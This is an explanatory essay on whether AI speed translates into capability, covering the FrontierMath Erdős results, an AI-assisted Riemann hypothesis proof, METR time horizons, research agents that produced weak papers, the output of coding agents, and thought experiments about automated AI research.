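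Mingjie Liu and colleagues at the chip company Nvidia reached a different conclusion. They trained a small model for much longer than usual, on a wider mix of tasks that included logic puzzles. The trained model succeeded on some tasks that the original model failed no matter how many attempts it had. On some mathematics problems, where the original model was already good, they saw little or no such gain.

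The two findings are compatible, since short training on familiar problems may mostly strengthen what a model can already do, while longer training on unfamiliar problems teaches it new abilities. Yue and colleagues also found that a model can acquire new ways of reasoning by learning from a stronger model's worked answers. A model that fails a problem a few hundred times may still have a one-in-a-million chance of solving it, so "new ability" in these experiments means a success rate that rose from zero or close to it.

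By 2026, AI systems were solving problems that no person had solved. This makes it less plausible that training only helps a model retrieve what people have already written. It does not settle the dispute, because the untrained model could still have found these solutions given enough attempts.

### Open problems under a fixed budget

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed well over a thousand problems, and AI systems have reportedly solved some of them. These reports are hard to interpret because failures seldom become public. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem*, a database that also recorded failed attempts put the success rate in early 2026 at 1 to 2 percent, with most successes on easier problems.

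*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes a controlled test of AI models on 68 unsolved conjectures. Thomas Bloom, who keeps an online catalogue of Erdős's problems, selected conjectures that he considered especially interesting and difficult. Any solution had to be worth a paper in a high-level journal. Each model got one attempt at each conjecture, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours, and had to write its proof or disproof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

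A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. The two solutions cost $218 and $247, and took 15 and 16 hours.

Astra and Sol had the same budget, so Astra didn't win by spending more. Its tokens cost about twice as much as Sol's, so the same money bought roughly half as many. This doesn't show that Astra did less computing, because a larger model may need more computing per token, and prices only loosely follow computing costs. But if Astra differed from Sol only in producing more tokens per dollar, it would have had more tokens than Sol on the same budget, and it had fewer.

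A faster chip would hardly have changed the result. Astra's unsuccessful attempts ended without a verified proof when the money ran out. At the same price per token, a chip twice as fast would have ended each attempt the same way in half the time.

An accounting problem gave Astra a larger budget than intended. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so the software charged it at Sol's lower rates, and attempts that used up the whole budget actually cost between $545 and $572. Adamczewski and Bloom later counted only solutions that had cost $300 or less at the real prices. This excluded a third conjecture, which Astra had disproved at a cost of $405.

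The conjecture concerns sets of whole numbers in which no two different groups add up to the same total, such as 3, 5, 6 and 7. The set 1, 2, 4 and 8 also has this property, but its largest number is 8 rather than 7. Erdős conjectured that the largest of *n* such numbers is always at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Astra disproved this by showing that the largest number can fall below any fixed fraction of 2ⁿ.

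Epoch AI then made more attempts with Astra, with larger budgets and various changes to the software around the model. Across all attempts it solved five of the 68:

| Problem | Attempts that succeeded | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that all this cost over $220,000, against roughly $20,000 for the original run. Spending was therefore about eleven times as high, while the number of solutions was two and a half times as high, or less than twice as high if one counts the conjecture that the budget rule excluded. The comparison uses the same model with different amounts of computing, but it doesn't isolate the effect of computing, because the software also differed and some problems got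 more attempts than others.

The model solved two problems on every attempt and two others on only one of three attempts, so a single run can miss a problem the model is able to solve. It made two to five attempts at most of the other problems, and all 172 of these attempts failed. If the average chance of success had been 2 percent, there would have been only a 3 percent chance of 172 failures in a row, so the true average was probably lower. It could be 1 percent, in which case a few thousand more attempts would solve many of these problems, or it could be practically zero.

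Astra sometimes produced a different argument when it was run again on the same problem. On a first inspection, Adamczewski and Bloom thought there were three distinct arguments among the six disproofs of problem 74, and three among the four proofs of problem 126.

Requiring Lean makes the scores a cautious measure of mathematical ability, because a model may find the argument but run out of money while writing it in Lean. Epoch AI gives the example of an earlier AI solution to another Erdős problem, which took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical prose and 1.2 million lines in Lean, chiefly because Lean's library lacked a result that the prose version could cite without proof.

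The failures are also weak evidence about the limits of AI in general. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), which tracks the problems, lists 17 of the 68 as solved by 29 October 2026, many of them in an OpenAI release of more than 700 proofs. A more capable model or a far larger budget could explain these solutions, and their number alone does not show which.

### Fast mathematics

Mathematicians who work with these systems often say they save time. In The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings*, Abhishek Saha of Queen Mary University of London says he spent a day with GPT-5.5 Pro on routine work that would once have taken him weeks. Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medal winner, had spent a lot of time on two problems that an OpenAI model then solved on its first attempt.

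Both reports are about how long it took to reach a solution. Saha's example fits the idea of an assistant that does what Saha would have done, only faster. Gowers's fits less well, because he doesn't know whether he would have found the solutions at all. Success on the first attempt also suggests that the model had more than a tiny chance of finding a solution, though it may have tried and rejected many ideas while reasoning.

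In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He had worked on the proof with Claude, the company's model. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the Lean community checked the proof, 17 million lines of code, and certified it correct. Alpöge wrote that Claude had "far outpaced" him near the end.

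He also said their work had produced over 250,000 pages. Someone who wrote ten pages a day would need 68 years for that, so speed clearly mattered. Volume alone probably does not explain the proof, since number theorists have together written far more than that since 1859. It is unclear how much of the proof came from having many ideas, how much from having good ones, and how much from Alpöge. Claude's speed also created work for other people. Alpöge said he was presenting a complete argument before he had mastered the mathematics around it, and without Lean the checking might have taken years.

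### What METR's time horizon measures

Newspapers often report that AI can now do tasks that take a certain number of hours. The figure usually comes from METR, an organisation that tests AI models, and refers to how long the tasks take people, not how fast the AI works. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and tests a model on the same tasks. It then calculates the human task length at which the model succeeds half the time, which is called the model's 50 percent time horizon.

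In a simplified version, if a task takes a person *t* hours and the model's horizon is *h* hours:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + t ÷ h)

A model with a horizon of four hours would then have an 80 percent chance on a one-hour task, 50 percent on a four-hour task and 20 percent on a 16-hour task. (METR also estimates how steeply success falls with length, which this version fixes.)

The formula doesn't include the model's own working time. A model with a four-hour horizon might finish a four-hour task in ten minutes or take all night. Its horizon would stay the same on chips 14 times as fast, unless a time limit had been cutting its attempts short.

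Greater reliability can lengthen the horizon a great deal. Suppose a task is a chain of steps, and one mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 99 percent of the time has an even chance of completing 69 steps. At 99.9 percent, it has the same chance of completing 693. Making a tenth as many mistakes lengthens its horizon tenfold, even if the model is no faster. Real agents can also notice and repair their mistakes, which lengthens the horizon because fewer mistakes ruin the task.

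Researchers have also tried to estimate how well models do without a chain of thought, the reasoning a model normally writes out before it answers. Removing it limits how many steps the model can take, so the result is closer to measuring what the model can do at a glance. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* gives a central estimate of 7.2 hours, but the 95 percent interval starts at 13 minutes and has no upper bound. Astra gets nearly everything right on ten of the benchmarks used, so they can't measure how much further its ability extends. Adding hypothetical benchmarks to the analysis lowers some of the estimates to around 20 minutes.

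### Researchers with time to spare

Lean can check a proof, but no program can reliably check whether a piece of research was worth doing. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on this kind of work. These agents are language models that can run programs, search the web and work on their own for days. The researchers took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about the personas language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect a change in the character of the data fed to a certain kind of model.

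Agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each question, $3,000 for model usage, and separate funds for running experiments. The original authors reviewed the agents' papers as they would a conference submission. They gave one paper 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

The agents did all the engineering. They read the literature, repaired crashed machines and ran hundreds of experiments, and their first hypotheses resembled those of the original authors. But they tested these hypotheses on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and dropped them when the results were disappointing. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other tried a few signals without success and concluded that no such signal could work, a conclusion its reviewer called "a huge leap".

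Lack of speed did not hold the agents back, since both finished with more than half of the model budget unspent and hours left. The organisers gave them an extra day, and both papers still failed. Neither agent had fundamentally changed its approach after the first ten hours. If they had worked ten times faster, they would have produced the same weak papers by the first evening.

Perhaps one could run the agent a thousand times and use a good enough automatic judge to pick out the rare success. Kirgis and colleagues found some support for this, because the agents' own automated reviews never recommended acceptance and listed many of the faults that the human reviewers raised later. However, both papers were bad, so the experiment can't show whether the judge recognises quality or rejects everything. Human judges are unreliable too. When NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, the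 committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions.

The experiment covered only two questions, and the reviewers had their own preferred answers and knew that an AI had written the papers. Repeating it on one question with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software produced nearly all the same problems. Newer models may do better. The experiment still shows an unusually clear difference between doing the work quickly and knowing which work to do.

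### More code and slightly more software

Agents that write code quickly are in wide use, so economists can measure the effects of their speed. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared developers who took up AI tools with similar developers who had not. Tools that complete a line of code raised the number of commits, or saved changes, by 40 percent. The total increase was 140 percent with interactive agents and 180 percent with agents that work on their own.

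The number of projects rose by only 50 percent, and the number of releases (finished versions for people to use) by 30 percent. Four large app marketplaces had somewhat more new apps, but total app use did not increase.

Demirer and colleagues explain this by weak links, the steps that people still do, such as deciding what to build and checking that it works. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort. An elasticity of 0.25 means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. If AI and human effort count equally, a common formula in economics gives:

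output = (½ × AI⁻³ + ½ × human⁻³)^(−1/3)

AI effort and human effort both start at 1, so output starts at 1. If AI effort rises to 2.8 and human effort stays the same, output rises by 24 percent. Even infinite AI effort would raise output by only 26 percent. The equal weights are only an illustration, but a ceiling exists whenever the elasticity is below one, much like the limit in Amdahl's law.

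Commits are a crude measure of work, since an agent may save its changes more often than a person does. People also have limited time for apps, so total use might not rise even if every app became excellent. Still, one kind of activity nearly tripled while finished products rose by less than a third, which is a good reason not to treat speed on a task as speed on the whole job.

### The slow corporation

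One could reply that these people are only a bottleneck for now. If AI did all the work of an AI company, no step would have to wait for a slower human. In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* (2025), Greenblatt and Lifland compare three imaginary companies with the same total amount of computing for experiments to explore how much faster such a company would progress.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
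|---|---|---|---|
| Time to work | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their quality | The median at a leading AI company | The usual mixture | The best 100 in the world |

AutomatedCorp is a hypothetical company whose 200,000 AI researchers think 50 times as fast as people, so they experience 50 years in one calendar year. Most readers will expect SlowCorp to achieve much less than NormalCorp. Greenblatt, the main author, guesses that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of its year to match SlowCorp's results. The step from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp resembles the step from SlowCorp to NormalCorp, with an even larger increase in staff, so it should also speed up progress by at least ten times. His best guess is 20 times. Anyone who expects slower researchers to achieve much less, but faster ones to achieve little more, has to explain why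 extra speed would stop helping at just the speed humans think now.

There is a possible explanation. The formula from the last example can also describe labour and computing, with computing held fixed. The table shows what happens to progress when only the amount of labour changes:

| Elasticity between labour and computing | 50 times less labour | 50 times more labour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 times slower | 7 times faster |
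| 0.25 | 40 times slower | 1.26 times faster |

With an elasticity of 1, the formula becomes the square root of labour times computing, and the two steps are symmetrical, as the thought experiment suggests. They are not symmetrical with an elasticity of 0.25, although a company that started with more computing per researcher would gain much more from extra labour. Greenblatt and Lifland consider a version of this objection. A farmer with a hundredth of the usual water will harvest far less wheat, but a hundred times the usual water won't increase the harvest much on the same land.

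They answer that the computing used in AI research has grown more than ten-million-fold since 2012 without either input becoming useless, so there is probably no narrow range in which the two must be balanced. One reader replied that the scarce input may be the number of experiments close to the size of the largest current models, which has not grown in the same way. Fast researchers can run thousands of small experiments if lessons from small models carry over to large ones, but otherwise they will have to wait. Nobody has measured the elasticity well enough to settle this, and the figure of 0.25 comes from software developers working with AI, so there is no good reason to assume it applies here.

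The need to reorganise also makes the comparison less even. A company designed around a year of work would stop functioning if it had only a week, and some of SlowCorp's trouble would come from that disruption. AutomatedCorp would have to reorganise too, but it would have 50 years to do it.

The thought experiment doesn't isolate the effect of speed, because AutomatedCorp's staff are also far more numerous than NormalCorp's and much better. A test of speed alone would give the same 4,000 people fifty years, and Greenblatt and Lifland give no figure for that case. The quality of the staff matters a great deal here. Researchers as good as the best 100 in the world would presumably find a use for the extra decades, but the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested had six days and settled on their approach during the first.
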